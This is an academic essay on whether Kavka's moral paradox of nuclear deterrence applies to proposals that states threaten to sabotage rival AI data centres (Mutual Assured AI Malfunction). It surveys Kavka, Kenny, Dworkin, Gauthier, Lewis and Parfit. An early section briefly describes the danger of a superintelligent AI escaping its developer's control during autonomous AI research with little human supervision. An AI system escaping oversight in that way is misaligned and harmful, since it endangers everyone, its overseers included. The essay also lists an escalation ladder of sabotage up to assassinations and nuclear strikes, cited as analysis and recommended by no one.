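# Whether Threats Against AI Facilities Escape the Wrongful-Intention Paradox of Deterrence

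## The nuclear paradox and the proposal to threaten AI facilities

The moral paradox of nuclear deterrence is that a state may be able to prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to do something wrong. If the attack came anyway, the threatened retaliation would kill millions of people who had no part in ordering the attack, and it would come too late to save the victims. Since 2025, some strategists have proposed that states threaten to sabotage the data centres where a rival is trying to build an artificial intelligence (AI) powerful enough to dominate other states. Such sabotage might be morally permissible, and if it is, the threat may escape the paradox.

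In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) described the nuclear case from the side of one superpower, nation N. Threatening nuclear retaliation is N's only reliable means of preventing an attack, or blackmail that would end with its rival dominating the world. N is confident that the threat will work, provided N means it. N also recognises that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if a surprise attack obliterated it. Kavka grants that retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and keep them from ruling the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent civilians and set back the world's recovery immeasurably, and the extra fallout might wipe out the human race.

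N's intention to retaliate is conditional, meaning an intention to do something if a stated condition comes about. Kavka argues that such an intention can be wrong even if the condition is never met. He gives the example of a man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult, and who never does so only because the neighbour happens not to insult him again. Kavka judges the man to be as bad, or nearly as bad, as if the insult and the killing had both taken place. This judgement rests on what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle: it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, what one knows it would be wrong to do. By this principle, N's intention is wrong even though it may be keeping the peace.

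Unlike the angry neighbour, N forms its intention to prevent the condition from ever coming about, and if the plan works N kills nobody. Kavka calls such intentions "self-stultifying". He thinks the principle is least trustworthy in these cases, because it is based only on the intended act and leaves out how the intention itself affects other people's conduct.

A state might avoid the paradox by bluffing, since pretending to be ready to retaliate would deter just as well as long as the adversary believed it. Kavka grants that bluffing will usually be promising, and that few real situations therefore meet his four conditions for the paradox, though nuclear deterrence may. A bluff is likely to fail if the bluffer lies badly, the adversary is shrewd, or the bluffer is a group that decides collectively, such as a government. Kavka's nation N fears that leaks or espionage would expose its bluff.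 A government that had privately resolved never to fire would have to hide this from most of its own officers, who train to fire on command. Kavka also cites strategists, including Herman Kahn, who held that nuclear deterrence works only if the state really intends to retaliate.

### Threats to cities and threats to weapons

In the opening chapter of Osinga and Sweijs's 2021 volume on deterrence, Lawrence Freedman writes that A deters B when B holds back from a particular step because A has led B to expect that it would lose more than it gained by taking that step. In the AI case, B is the developer state, whose AI project is under threat.

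Freedman recounts that in the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, showed that a well-designed first strike against a country's nuclear weapons might leave that country unable to retaliate. The remedy was a second-strike capability, the ability to survive such an attack and still retaliate. Submarines carrying ballistic missiles eventually provided it. Once both superpowers had this capability, neither could win a nuclear war. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

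A "countervalue" nuclear threat is aimed at cities and the people in them, while a "counterforce" threat is aimed at missiles, bases and other military forces. Counterforce threats look much easier to justify, and in 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, publicly endorsed them. He said that in a nuclear war following a major attack on NATO, the main objective should be to destroy the enemy's forces, not his civilian population. But in the same speech he said the alliance would keep enough striking power in reserve "to destroy an enemy society if driven to it". This reserve was meant to give the enemy a reason to spare Western cities. The plan therefore still included a threat to civilians, and the paradox applies as much to a threat held in reserve as to a primary one.

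### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The proposal to threaten AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It describes a regime in which rivals preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of such a system. The paper calls this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), alluding to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

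Two dangers are supposed to justify the threat. The first is a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even make its rivals' nuclear deterrents useless. Promises would not help much. Russia, they note, would not be reassured by an American promise to use the system peacefully. The second danger is loss of control, in which the AI escapes the control of the state that built it and threatens everyone, including that state and its allies.

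In their view, both dangers are most likely to arise from what they call an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research and development that AI systems carry out with full autonomy rather than as assistants to people. A recursion could turn a lead of months into one that no rival could overcome, and it would also leave the systems designing their successors under very little human supervision. The developer state's moral position differs between the two dangers. In the first, the harm depends on what its leaders would choose to do with their power, whereas in the second they may intend no harm but are risking other people's lives.

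Sabotage here means any deliberate disabling of an AI project. The proposal arranges the methods on an escalation ladder, which starts with espionage and covert interference and rises to open cyberattacks, then to "kinetic" (physical) attacks such as missile strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities that threaten assets unconnected with AI. The paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that *Superintelligence Strategy* presents kinetic attack as a last resort. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, the ladder gives the developer state a chance to back down and lets a deterrer that doubts whether gentler measures will work find out by trying them.

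*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's review of the debate about artificial superintelligence (ASI), lists what China might do to stop an American project. The list draws partly on the original paper and partly on Delaney's own thinking. It escalates from cyberattacks on training runs to cut cables, the assassination of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and finally nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the continental United States. Delaney thinks the later options are much less likely than the earlier ones, and he isn't recommending any of them. But someone told only that one state threatens to "maim" another's AI project can't tell whether anybody would die.

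Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM partly as a description. They argue that destabilising AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so MAIM "already describes" the strategic position of the leading AI powers. Its proponents were more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they wrote that they expected it to become the default regime. Delaney separates this prediction from the recommendation that states should aim at such a regime and make it stable. He breaks the prediction into three steps and gives each a rough probability: about 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally; about 60% that, expecting this, it would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months; and about 60% that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%, though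 the figures are one analyst's guesses. The separation matters morally because predicting that states will sabotage one another does not involve intending anything, so the question of wrongful intention arises only once a government adopts the threat as its own.

It is far from clear that any government has. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks a national AI deterrence strategy tenth in importance and says that it would fill a "significant gap in U.S. strategy". Unlike MAIM, which threatens sabotage, the strategy it describes would deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging American AI by committing the United States to responses such as economic sanctions. A state that relied on MAIM might therefore find that another state was trying to deter its sabotage.

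To make the regime safer, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss in advance which activities would provoke sabotage, to accept inspection of data centres, and to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to build large data centres far from population centres, a policy they call "city avoidance", so that an attack would not endanger a city. Most of that precaution falls to the developer state, which chooses the site, since the deterrer can only choose whether to attack. Critics doubt that the forbidden activities can be defined or detected well enough, and fear that sabotage would end in war.

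### A different target and an earlier strike

MAIM differs from the nuclear case in a way that bears on the paradox, because its central target is a facility. A cyberattack that corrupted a training run might injure no one, and even a missile fired at a remote data centre is aimed at machines, whereas a threat to cities works by putting their inhabitants in danger.

The second difference is timing. Under MAD the deterrer strikes after it has suffered the harm it feared, when the threat has already failed, whereas under MAIM it would strike while the project was still unfinished. Hendrycks and Khoja insist on this distinction between retaliating and disrupting a project before it succeeds. If a deterrer's warnings went unheeded under MAIM, it would still have its original reason for making the threat, which was to stop the project, and that would also be a reason to strike. Nation N has no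 such reason left. This difference depends on how well sabotage works, and MIRI doubts that it would do much more than delay a determined developer.

Strategists draw a related distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial makes the adversary expect the forbidden step to fail. MIRI gives the example of arming an ally so that it can resist an invasion. Punishment threatens separate harm that would leave the adversary worse off even if the step succeeded, such as economic sanctions against an invader or the nuclear destruction of an attacker's cities. Threatening to disable the AI project is denial, but threatening wider hostilities or assets unrelated to AI is punishment.

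The target alone does not show whether a threat is one of denial or punishment. Cutting a city's power might be denial, if the same lines feed the data centre, or it might be punishment, meant to make the population suffer until its government gives in. Both plans involve the same power cut, but the second uses the population's suffering as a means.

The earlier timing creates another difficulty, because a state that strikes first has not yet been attacked. Pre-emptive force answers an attack that is under way or about to begin, after the enemy has decided on war. Preventive force answers a danger that the state expects later, and it is much harder to justify because the feared attack may never come. Proponents of MAIM have used both terms. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the sabotage preventive, while Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption and compare it with American action against Iran's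 nuclear programme. On the usual definitions "preventive" fits better, at least where the developer state is still training its system and has ordered no attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would resist the implication, since they hold that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, and that sabotage in reply is self-defence. They are answering Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who had called the threat "unilateral and coercive". The two sides disagree about what the developer state has done, and agreeing on a term would not resolve that.

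### The order of the questions

Before asking whether a state may bomb a data centre, anyone judging the threat needs to know whether the deterring state is in Kavka's predicament, and so whether it must really intend the strike or could get the same result by bluffing. They also need to know what the state would gain by striking after the threat had failed, since a state that could only lose by carrying out its threat faces a problem of rationality as well as the moral one.

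There is also a logical question that can be considered without knowing any facts about AI. If the strike would be permissible, does it follow that the intention to carry it out is innocent? If it does, the remaining question is whether the strike would be permissible. That depends on whether people who have attacked no one can still be liable to force, meaning that they have done something that removes their right not to be harmed in the defence of others. It also depends on who else would be hurt and whether that harm would be out of proportion to the danger.

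Favourable answers to these questions would apply only to a single strike on a project that really was dangerous. Governments seldom make such specific threats, so anyone judging a threat must also ask what else the deterrer has said it will do if the first strike fails, and how likely it is to hit a project it has misunderstood.

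## The conditions that make a deterrent threat morally paradoxical

A robber who intends to shoot anyone who won't hand over a wallet is doing wrong, but his intention is not morally paradoxical. Seager (2010), in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?*, describes a moral paradox as a case in which about equally plausible moral principles lead to radically different judgements of the same action. In nuclear deterrence, that action is forming the intention to retaliate. It is wrong under the Wrongful Intentions Principle, but its likely consequences may make it seem a duty. Kavka tries to specify when the case for forming the intention is strong enough to stand against the principle.

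### Why the principle seems obvious

Philosophers seldom argue for the principle, because few have doubted it. Kavka finds at least tacit acceptance of it in writers as different as Aquinas, Kant and Bentham, and he gives three reasons for its appeal. First, if a man sets out to commit murder and fails only because his victim has a fatal heart attack first, most people think he is as bad as a murderer. Second, if he changes his mind instead, they think he has corrected a moral failing, which implies that the intention was already wrong. Third, it is often convenient to treat an intention as the beginning of an act, so it seems natural to give the intention the same moral status as the whole act.

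These reasons seem to apply to conditional intentions too. If a man resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult and the neighbour never insults him again, only the neighbour's restraint has prevented the killing, much as only a heart attack prevented the would-be murderer from carrying out his plan. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) rejects the argument from this principle against nuclear deterrence, but he agrees that a conditional intention involves the same commitment as any other.

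A condition can still make a moral difference. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny (1985), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, gives the example of intending to imprison someone if a court convicts him. This is legitimate because it is legitimate to imprison people whom a court has convicted, but intending to imprison him whatever the verdict would not be. Whether a conditional intention is legitimate depends on whether the act would be permissible once the condition was met. The chance that the condition will never be met does not excuse intending an impermissible act.

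### The four conditions

Kavka calls a case that produces the paradox a Special Deterrent Situation. A deterrer is in one when it reasonably and correctly believes four things, to which one-word names are attached here for ease of reference:

1. Necessity: to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, the deterrer probably has to intend, conditionally, to apply a harmful sanction to innocent people.
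2. Effectiveness: this intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. Scale: the offence and the sanction would both do very great harm, and the sanction would do roughly as much as the offence, or less.
4. Wrongness: if the offence took place anyway, the deterrer would have conclusive moral reasons not to apply the sanction.

Nation N believes it meets all four conditions, but that belief must also be correct. A government that wrongly believed its threat was effective would not be in a Special Deterrent Situation.

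Kavka reworded the scale condition in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987). The deterrer now has to ask whether the harms and their probabilities, taken together, substantially favour having the intention, rather than compare only the size of the two harms. Suppose, to use invented figures, that N faces a 20% chance of an attack that would kill 50 million people, and that its retaliation would kill another 100 million. If N does not intend to retaliate, the expected number of deaths is 10 million (20% of 50 million). If forming the intention cut the chance of an attack to 1%, the expected number would fall to 1.5 million (1% of 150 million), including the victims of retaliation. N would fail the original condition, because its retaliation would kill twice as many people as the attack, but it could pass the later one. If the intention cut the chance of an attack only to 10%, the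 expected number of deaths would rise to 15 million. The intention reduces expected deaths only if it brings the chance of an attack below about 7%.

### The utilitarian assumption

Kavka needs a moral premise, in addition to the four conditions, to show that forming the intention is right. His premise is that when a very great deal is at stake, such as the lives of very many people, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences, even if other moral considerations count against it. He thinks any reasonable ethics must contain some form of this premise.

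He then restricts this assumption in three ways. It applies only to preventing great harm, not to producing benefits, and only where people will probably suffer serious injustice if the agent holds back. These two limits bring it close to the view of philosophers such as Thomas Nagel and Robert Nozick, who treat some moral rules as nearly absolute and allow exceptions only to avert catastrophe. The third restriction accommodates true absolutists, who hold that certain acts, such as deliberately killing the innocent, are wrong whatever the consequences of refraining. It limits the assumption to cases where the agent runs at most a small risk of committing such an act. A deterrer whose threat is very likely to work seems to meet this condition, since forming an intention to kill is not yet killing anyone.

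The risk that deterrence will fail grows the longer the policy lasts. A 1% chance each year becomes a chance of about 33% over forty years, so a policy that satisfies the restriction in any single year might fail it over a generation. Nobody knows the figures for nuclear deterrence. Gerald Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, repeats the remark of a State Department official who had heard years of talk about calculated risk: "I have never seen a calculation." Kavka later allowed for this by extending the assumption to cases where no one can calculate reliable expectations but some possible outcomes are vastly worse than others. This makes the assumption usable, but leaves more room for disagreement about which action it supports.

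### Right to intend, wrong to do

The wrongness condition implies that it would be wrong for N to retaliate. The other three conditions imply that N probably must form the intention to retaliate in order to prevent a catastrophe, that forming it would very likely succeed, and that the expected good of forming it far outweighs the expected harm. Under the utilitarian assumption, it is therefore right for N to form the intention. So it can be right to form an intention to do what one knows would be wrong. This is Kavka's first paradox, and it contradicts the Wrongful Intentions Principle.

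An intention usually matters only because it leads to an act, so it is reasonable to judge the intention by the act, as the principle does. But some intentions also have what Kavka calls autonomous effects, which occur whether or not anyone acts on the intention. An enemy that detects N's resolve and therefore doesn't attack is responding to the intention itself, and N forms the intention solely to produce this effect.

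Deterrent intentions also reveal less than ordinary ones about the people who hold them. Someone who intends to go to Paris normally wants to be in Paris, or wants something that going there will bring. The deterrer, whose intention is self-stultifying, wants to have the intention but may have no wish to carry it out. One can still infer that the deterrer accepts some risk of applying the sanction.

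Kavka later set out the problem as three propositions that cannot all be true. The first is that it would be wrong to retaliate. The second is that it is permissible to form the intention to retaliate, since nothing else will reliably prevent the attack. The third is that it is wrong to form an intention to do what it would be wrong to do. He observes that the American Catholic bishops appeared to endorse all three in their pastoral letter on nuclear weapons. Those Kavka calls "traditionalists" reject the second proposition. "Retaliators", chiefly the philosopher David Gauthier, deny that retaliation would be wrong, or at least that it would be irrational. Kavka himself would restrict the third proposition.

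Traditionalists have offered examples of conditional intentions that are plainly wrong even though the person will probably never act on them. Douglas Lackey imagines someone who resolves to spit in the face of any member of a certain minority he meets, knowing that he is unlikely to meet one. James Sterba uses the example of a robber demanding money. Kavka answers that neither example is a Special Deterrent Situation, because the spitter prevents nothing and the robber is not averting an unjust catastrophe. He then adds the missing conditions. Suppose that the spitter's family will massacre members of the minority if any of them approaches him, and that only his known resolve to rebuff them will keep them away. Or suppose that the victim stole the money from the robber, who needs it at once for an operation to save his child's life. The intentions no longer look so clearly wrong. The original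 examples were therefore too simple to test the claim, though the revised ones do not prove that such intentions are permissible.

### Why a good agent cannot form the intention

Kavka's second paradox is that if N's leader is both rational and morally good, he cannot form the intention to retaliate, even if he ought to. A good person treats conclusive moral reasons as settling what to do, and a rational person does not intend to do what he sees conclusive reasons against doing. In a Special Deterrent Situation, the leader knows that there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, so he could intend to retaliate only if he stopped being good or rational.

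Someone who wants to deter an attack could vow to retaliate, but he would only be trying to form the intention. A rational intention has to come from the agent's view of the reasons for the act, and all his reasons are for having the intention, not for retaliating. The difficulty arises because an intention is both the last stage of the act of forming it and the first stage of the act intended. Normally, judging it either way gives the same result. In deterrence the two judgments conflict, as they do for a small country that can keep out a large neighbour only by being disposed to fight a suicidal war.

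A vengeful leader would have no such trouble, since he wants to punish the attacker no matter who else suffers. So a bad person can do the right thing here when a good person cannot. This contradicts another principle that sounds almost true by definition, that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation.

The third paradox follows from the good leader's efforts to get round this. Strategists had suggested that a deterrer whose threats lack credibility might hand control to someone known to be vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka adds that a leader could also hand control to his own future self, if he first changed himself enough. He might try some kind of re-education, as a lazy student might enrol at a good college hoping that other students' habits will rub off. If it worked, he would come to care more about revenge than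 about innocent lives. It may therefore be right for a good person to try to corrupt himself, even though most people regard preserving one's own virtue as a special duty that includes all the others.

Kavka argues that even if bluffing is easier, a leader can bluff while he tries to acquire a real intention to retaliate. He also considers governments that already have this intention. If a leader is already corrupt enough to retaliate, it might be wrong for him to reform, because that would remove the deterrent. This version seems the closest to real politics, where new leaders inherit standing plans and trained officers and do not have to form the intention from scratch.

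Nagel argued that nobody can be justified in sacrificing his moral integrity, since doing what is justified would preserve it. Kavka replies that a person can lose virtue without doing anything wrong, by starting a process that he has good reason to start but that makes him a worse person.

### Moral views that avoid the paradoxes

Someone with a sufficiently one-sided morality can accept or reject all three paradoxes without discomfort. The act-utilitarian, who thinks the right act is always the one with the best consequences, accepts them and discards the principles they contradict. The person Kavka calls the Extreme Kantian thinks only character and the state of a person's will have moral significance. He recognises strict duties to preserve his own virtue and never to deliberately impose serious harm or risk on innocent people, so he rejects the utilitarian assumption and therefore the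 paradoxes.

An absolutist who forbids only acts such as killing the innocent still faces the paradoxes, because the assumption already allows for that prohibition. To escape them, an absolutist must also forbid intending such acts, deliberately becoming less virtuous, or knowingly taking the risk of committing such acts. None of these additions is strange, and many religious opponents of nuclear weapons accept at least the first. But the last would rule out a great deal, since people can rarely be certain that they will never be led into serious wrongdoing.

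A doctoral dissertation, *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989), goes further and defends the Wrongful Intentions Principle in every situation, arguing that any theory meant to guide action must include it. Against consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, it argues that rejecting the principle implies that a country needs a corrupt leader, and that good consequences could not justify looking for one. This is a fair practical worry, because a leader corrupt enough to carry out a massacre is unlikely to be corrupt only on the one occasion that deterrence requires. Kavka partly concedes the point by limiting his claim to cases where the total risk of wrongdoing that comes with forming the intention remains small.

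### Kenny and the willingness to kill

Kenny accepts the principle and condemns the deterrent. He first argues that no use of nuclear weapons could be both permissible and terrible enough to deter. Even strikes confined to military and economic targets would probably kill tens of millions of people in Eastern Europe. Such strikes would also be reckless against an enemy able to retaliate massively, unless that enemy held back out of fear for its own cities, but those who defended limited strikes had rejected the threat to cities as immoral.

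Kenny then considers an argument much like Kavka's, which a newspaper had attributed to the Jesuit Gerard Hughes. According to this argument, it is unclear that an intention is immoral if nothing else will prevent a disaster that one has a duty to prevent. Kenny regards a bishop's reply as decisive. The bishop argued that nobody can intend to respond to a situation he is certain will never arise, so there would be no wrongful intention if deterrence were certain to succeed, but it never is. Kavka objects that his own argument requires only a high enough likelihood of success. He seems right on this point, because the bishop gives no reason, apart from the disputed principle, why anything short of certainty makes the intention wrong.

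Kenny has a better argument. He concedes that a government can deter without intending to fire its weapons, as long as it has not ruled out firing them. But he holds that being willing to do something wrong is as bad as intending it, because to call an act absolutely wrong is to say that it is not an option. Merely possessing the weapons does not avoid this problem. He accepts that an enemy mostly fears the power to destroy it, whatever anyone announces, but a nation has that power only if people throughout the chain of command are prepared to give or obey the order. He thinks the military is an honourable profession, and he is horrified that the policy makes readiness for mass murder the mark of a good serviceman.

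He asks anyone who defends the deterrent what should be done if it fails. A defender who says "surrender" agrees with him morally, and the two can go on to discuss risks. He calls a defender who says the threat must then be carried out "a man with murder in his heart".

Defenders of deterrence may reply that a state of mind is a slight evil compared with the survival of millions. Kenny answers that a nuclear crisis would leave almost no time to think, perhaps thirty minutes for an intercontinental missile and ten for a cruise missile, so attitudes formed in peacetime would largely decide what happened. This is a good answer, but it changes the argument. The willingness to kill is now bad partly because it makes killing more likely, and a utilitarian can weigh that likelihood along with everything else.

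### Dworkin and the use of risk as a means

Dworkin thinks nuclear deterrence is wrong because of the way it uses innocent people. He compares two imaginary devices. An "autoretaliator", which he borrows from Kavka, takes control of half the missiles fired at its owner and sends them to targets the owner chose in advance, in this case the enemy's cities. A "bounce-back" system returns half the missiles to their launch sites, many of which happen to be near cities. Both might kill the same number of civilians, but Dworkin thinks it permissible to install the bounce-back system and wrong to install the autoretaliator.

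The two owners would respond differently if the civilians became safer. If the enemy scattered the population of its cities, the autoretaliator's owner would have to find new ways to endanger those people, or the threat would lose its force. If the enemy moved its launch sites into the desert, the owner of the bounce-back system would not have to change anything. Dworkin concludes that ordinary nuclear deterrence resembles the autoretaliator, since it too works only as long as the civilians remain at risk. A bluff does not resemble it, because the commander is not prepared to harm anyone. His officers may think that they would have to fire, but Dworkin takes them to intend only to obey orders, as soldiers everywhere do. Kenny could hardly accept this, since he objects precisely to a conditional willingness to massacre on command.

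Kavka grants that the two owners may differ in virtue but denies that either acts wrongly. He argues that a person in a room where dynamite is about to explode may throw it out of the window, even though it might injure a passer-by. Dworkin had also argued that people would not accept an institution that deliberately caused as many injuries as cars do. Kavka replies that people accept the family, although some parents deliberately hurt their children. Neither example has the feature Dworkin objects to, because throwing the dynamite would save the person just as well if the street were empty, and families do not achieve their purpose through the violence that occurs in some of them. A nuclear threat to a city does have that feature, since it would achieve nothing if the city were empty.

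Dworkin also reverses the usual order of justification, in which writers ask whether an act would be permissible before asking whether one may threaten it. He thinks that being entitled to make a threat can sometimes entitle one to carry it out. Suppose a state announces that drunk drivers must pay into a fund for the victims of road accidents. The announcement gives the state a right it would otherwise lack to take money from a drunk driver who has hurt nobody, because he had fair warning, could have avoided the payment, and had no right to drive drunk. A would-be aggressor is in a similar position, and one may threaten him with as much force as one could rightly use to stop his attack. The civilians of his country are not in that position, since they neither carry out the attack nor help those who do. The threat to them needs some other justification, and Dworkin can find none that would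 be addressed to them and that they would have reason to accept.

Kavka thinks this is too much to ask, because a state may quarantine people with an infectious disease without showing that each of them benefits. That is true, but quarantine protects others from a danger the patients carry, and the civilians in a threatened city may pose none.

### Deterring without the intention

These arguments all assume that the deterrer must really intend the sanction. Kavka's later chapter examines two policies that might make this unnecessary. Under "No Intention", a government keeps its weapons and plans but puts off deciding whether to use them until an attack comes. Under "Scrupulous Retaliation", it intends only limited strikes on military and economic assets far from population centres.

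He has doubts about both. Deterrence must never fail, even against reckless leaders who may come to power later, so a milder threat might be too weak when it mattered. A milder threat that made war more likely could also put enemy civilians in greater danger than the threat it replaced. An adversary that knew of a scrupulous policy could move its most valuable assets into cities. If the leaders instead adopted the policy in secret, the missile crews' intentions would not change.

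The No Intention policy raises the question of what it means for a state to intend something. Kavka proposes that a group intends to do something in certain circumstances if it has the means to do it, has plans for using those means, and would probably carry out those plans. A state could then intend to retaliate while its president was still undecided. It could even do so if every citizen privately meant to refuse, provided that each wrongly believed the others were willing and each would give in to the pressure when the time came. By this test, a government cannot avoid a wrongful intention just by leaving the decision open.

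A more recent attempt to keep all four conditions and the Wrongful Intentions Principle faces the same difficulty. Martyna Pustoszkin's Polish article on the ethics of nuclear deterrence, *Etyka nuklearnego odstraszania i racjonalność intencji warunkowych*, distinguishes the intention to deter from the intention to retaliate. She assumes that an intention takes its moral status from the act it aims at. Since deterring an attack is good and retaliating is wrong, the intention to deter is good and the intention to retaliate is wrong. A rational and moral leader can therefore adopt the intention to deter and act on it by bluffing, or by preparing to retaliate while leaving the final decision open.

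A leader who is undecided about retaliating may well exist. But Pustoszkin accepts that a leader who fully intends to retaliate from the start is neither moral nor rational, and under the necessity condition, nothing less than that intention is likely to deter. If an undecided leader could deter just as well, the state was not in a Special Deterrent Situation. Kenny had already rejected the idea that the aim of keeping the peace could replace the intention to retaliate, because a deterrer who makes a sincere threat has both, with peace as the purpose and the intention to retaliate as the means.

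Kavka concludes that no one knows whether nuclear deterrence meets his conditions. If it does, he would narrow the principle to exclude deterrent intentions in such situations, a solution close to David Lewis's in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). He concedes to the Traditionalists that there is something morally wrong with the intention itself and with the character of anyone who has it, but denies that it must be wrong to form it. He can hold both views because he reworded the principle. In 1978 it was that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, and in 1987 it was that it is wrong to form the intention. The new wording allows him to say that the deterrer does not act wrongly, but he must then accept the two other paradoxes, since only someone with a moral or rational defect could have the intention that it is right to form.

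### Checking a threat against the conditions

A threat that fails any one of the four conditions does not produce Kavka's paradox, but the failure does not always help the deterrer. If the sanction would be wrong and the threat fails on necessity, effectiveness or scale, his argument for forming the intention collapses and the Wrongful Intentions Principle stands unopposed. Only a threat that fails on wrongness escapes the principle's objection, which is why so much depends on whether a strike on an AI facility would be permissible. Anyone judging a particular threat can put the conditions as questions:

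1. Does the deterrer really have to intend harm to innocent people? If a bluff would work as well, or a threat that spared the innocent, it has no need of the wrongful intention and so cannot plead necessity.
2. Would the intention very likely prevent the offence? If not, the deterrer runs a substantial risk of having to choose between carrying out a wrongful threat and abandoning it, and the utilitarian assumption no longer applies.
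3. Is the offence catastrophic, and do the harms and probabilities together clearly favour forming the intention? If not, too little is at stake, or the threat is too dangerous, to override an ordinary moral objection.
4. Would it be wrong to carry out the threat once deterrence had failed? If not, the deterrer intends nothing that it knows to be wrong, and there is no conflict for the paradox to describe.

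## Whether carrying out the threat would be against the deterrer's own interests

A state could face a paradox of deterrence even if it ignored morality and asked only what would best serve its aims, whatever they were. Intending to retaliate may serve those aims very well, while actually retaliating after the threat has failed would serve them badly. Lewis distinguishes this paradox, which is about rationality, from the moral one that Kavka and Kenny mostly discussed, and he uses "paradoxical deterrence" to cover both. He thinks the two coincide when a state's aims are morally good and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them irrationally.

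Vorobej (1986), in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, identifies three preferences that produce the paradox about rationality. Nation B would like to attack nation A if A did not retaliate. A wants above all to avoid an attack. But if B did attack, A would rather not retaliate, since retaliating would leave A worse off. If B knows these preferences and knows that A is rational, B has no reason to believe A when it says it will retaliate.

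Strategists have long known about this difficulty. *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon 1996) describes an influential school of the 1950s that conceded a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but still saw a use for threatening one. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked that complete rationality, or a reputation for it, is sometimes no help to a deterrer. *Double Deterrence* (Zagare 2023) quotes this remark as a symptom of what is wrong with deterrence theory. Zagare thinks strategists can draw almost any conclusion from a logically inconsistent theory, including opposite ones. The inconsistency would disappear if retaliation were rational, which David Gauthier at first tried to show.

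In an invented example, the deterrer values an outcome with no offence at 1, acquiescing in an offence at 0.4, and retaliating at 0. The chance of an offence is 50% without a threat and 10% with a sincere one. Making no threat, and acquiescing if the offence comes, has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Making a sincere threat has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the threat is worth making. But if the offence happens anyway, acquiescing is worth 0.4 and retaliating 0, so carrying out the threat would be against the deterrer's interests. An equally effective bluff would be worth 0.94, because the deterrer could acquiesce if it failed, so the paradox arises only where a bluff would be less effective.

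### Gauthier's first answer

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier argued that the deterrer in this position should take the 0. On the usual view, an act is rational if it is the one most likely to serve the agent's aims at the time, and an intention is rational only if the intended act would be. Gauthier reasoned in the other direction, from the intention to the act. MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) reconstructs one of his arguments: nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational; it is rational to intend to retaliate, since that is the best way to prevent an attack; so retaliation must be rational. Gauthier allowed the deterrer to reconsider if its circumstances changed in a way it had not foreseen, but the failure of the threat did not count, because the deterrer had taken that possibility into account from the start.

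The same first step can support the opposite conclusion. If nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, and retaliation would be irrational, then nobody can rationally intend to retaliate. MacIntosh reports that Vorobej argued this way. Before an attack, the most useful disposition is a readiness to retaliate, but after an attack it is a readiness not to. So even someone who judges acts by the dispositions behind them should give up the readiness to retaliate once an attack has happened.

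Gauthier replied that the deterrer already considered what it would lose if deterrence failed when it chose its policy, so considering that loss again after the attack would count it twice. MacIntosh rejects this reply because the two calculations are about different situations, and he seems right. In the example, a 90% chance of 1 made it worth accepting a 10% chance of 0, but after the attack the deterrer can no longer get 1.

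The game theorists Brams and Kilgour think Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if the deterrer has committed itself in advance, so that retaliation is sure to follow. An automatic system would guarantee retaliation, but then nobody would be making the choice that Gauthier wanted to show was rational.

### Lewis's reply

Lewis thinks it can be rational to form an intention to retaliate but irrational to act on it. Gauthier had objected that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis sees no inconsistency, because forming the intention and retaliating are different acts, and he can approve of one and condemn the other. He admits that forming the intention might cause the retaliation if deterrence failed, which he calls "the sad thing" about such cases.

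Derek Parfit defends Lewis in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). He argues that a useful policy does not strictly require the harmful acts it may lead to. The disposition to retaliate deters an enemy, and if the policy works, nobody retaliates. If a useful disposition does lead to harmful acts, he regards them as side effects.

Parfit illustrates this with a case he credits to Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and the robber sees this and realises that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier agreed that taking the drug was rational, and said that the crazy acts were rational too, since they helped to convince the robber. Parfit therefore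 adds to the case that the robber already knows what the drug does, so the beating and burning achieve nothing. On Gauthier's view these acts are still rational, because they result from a useful disposition. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

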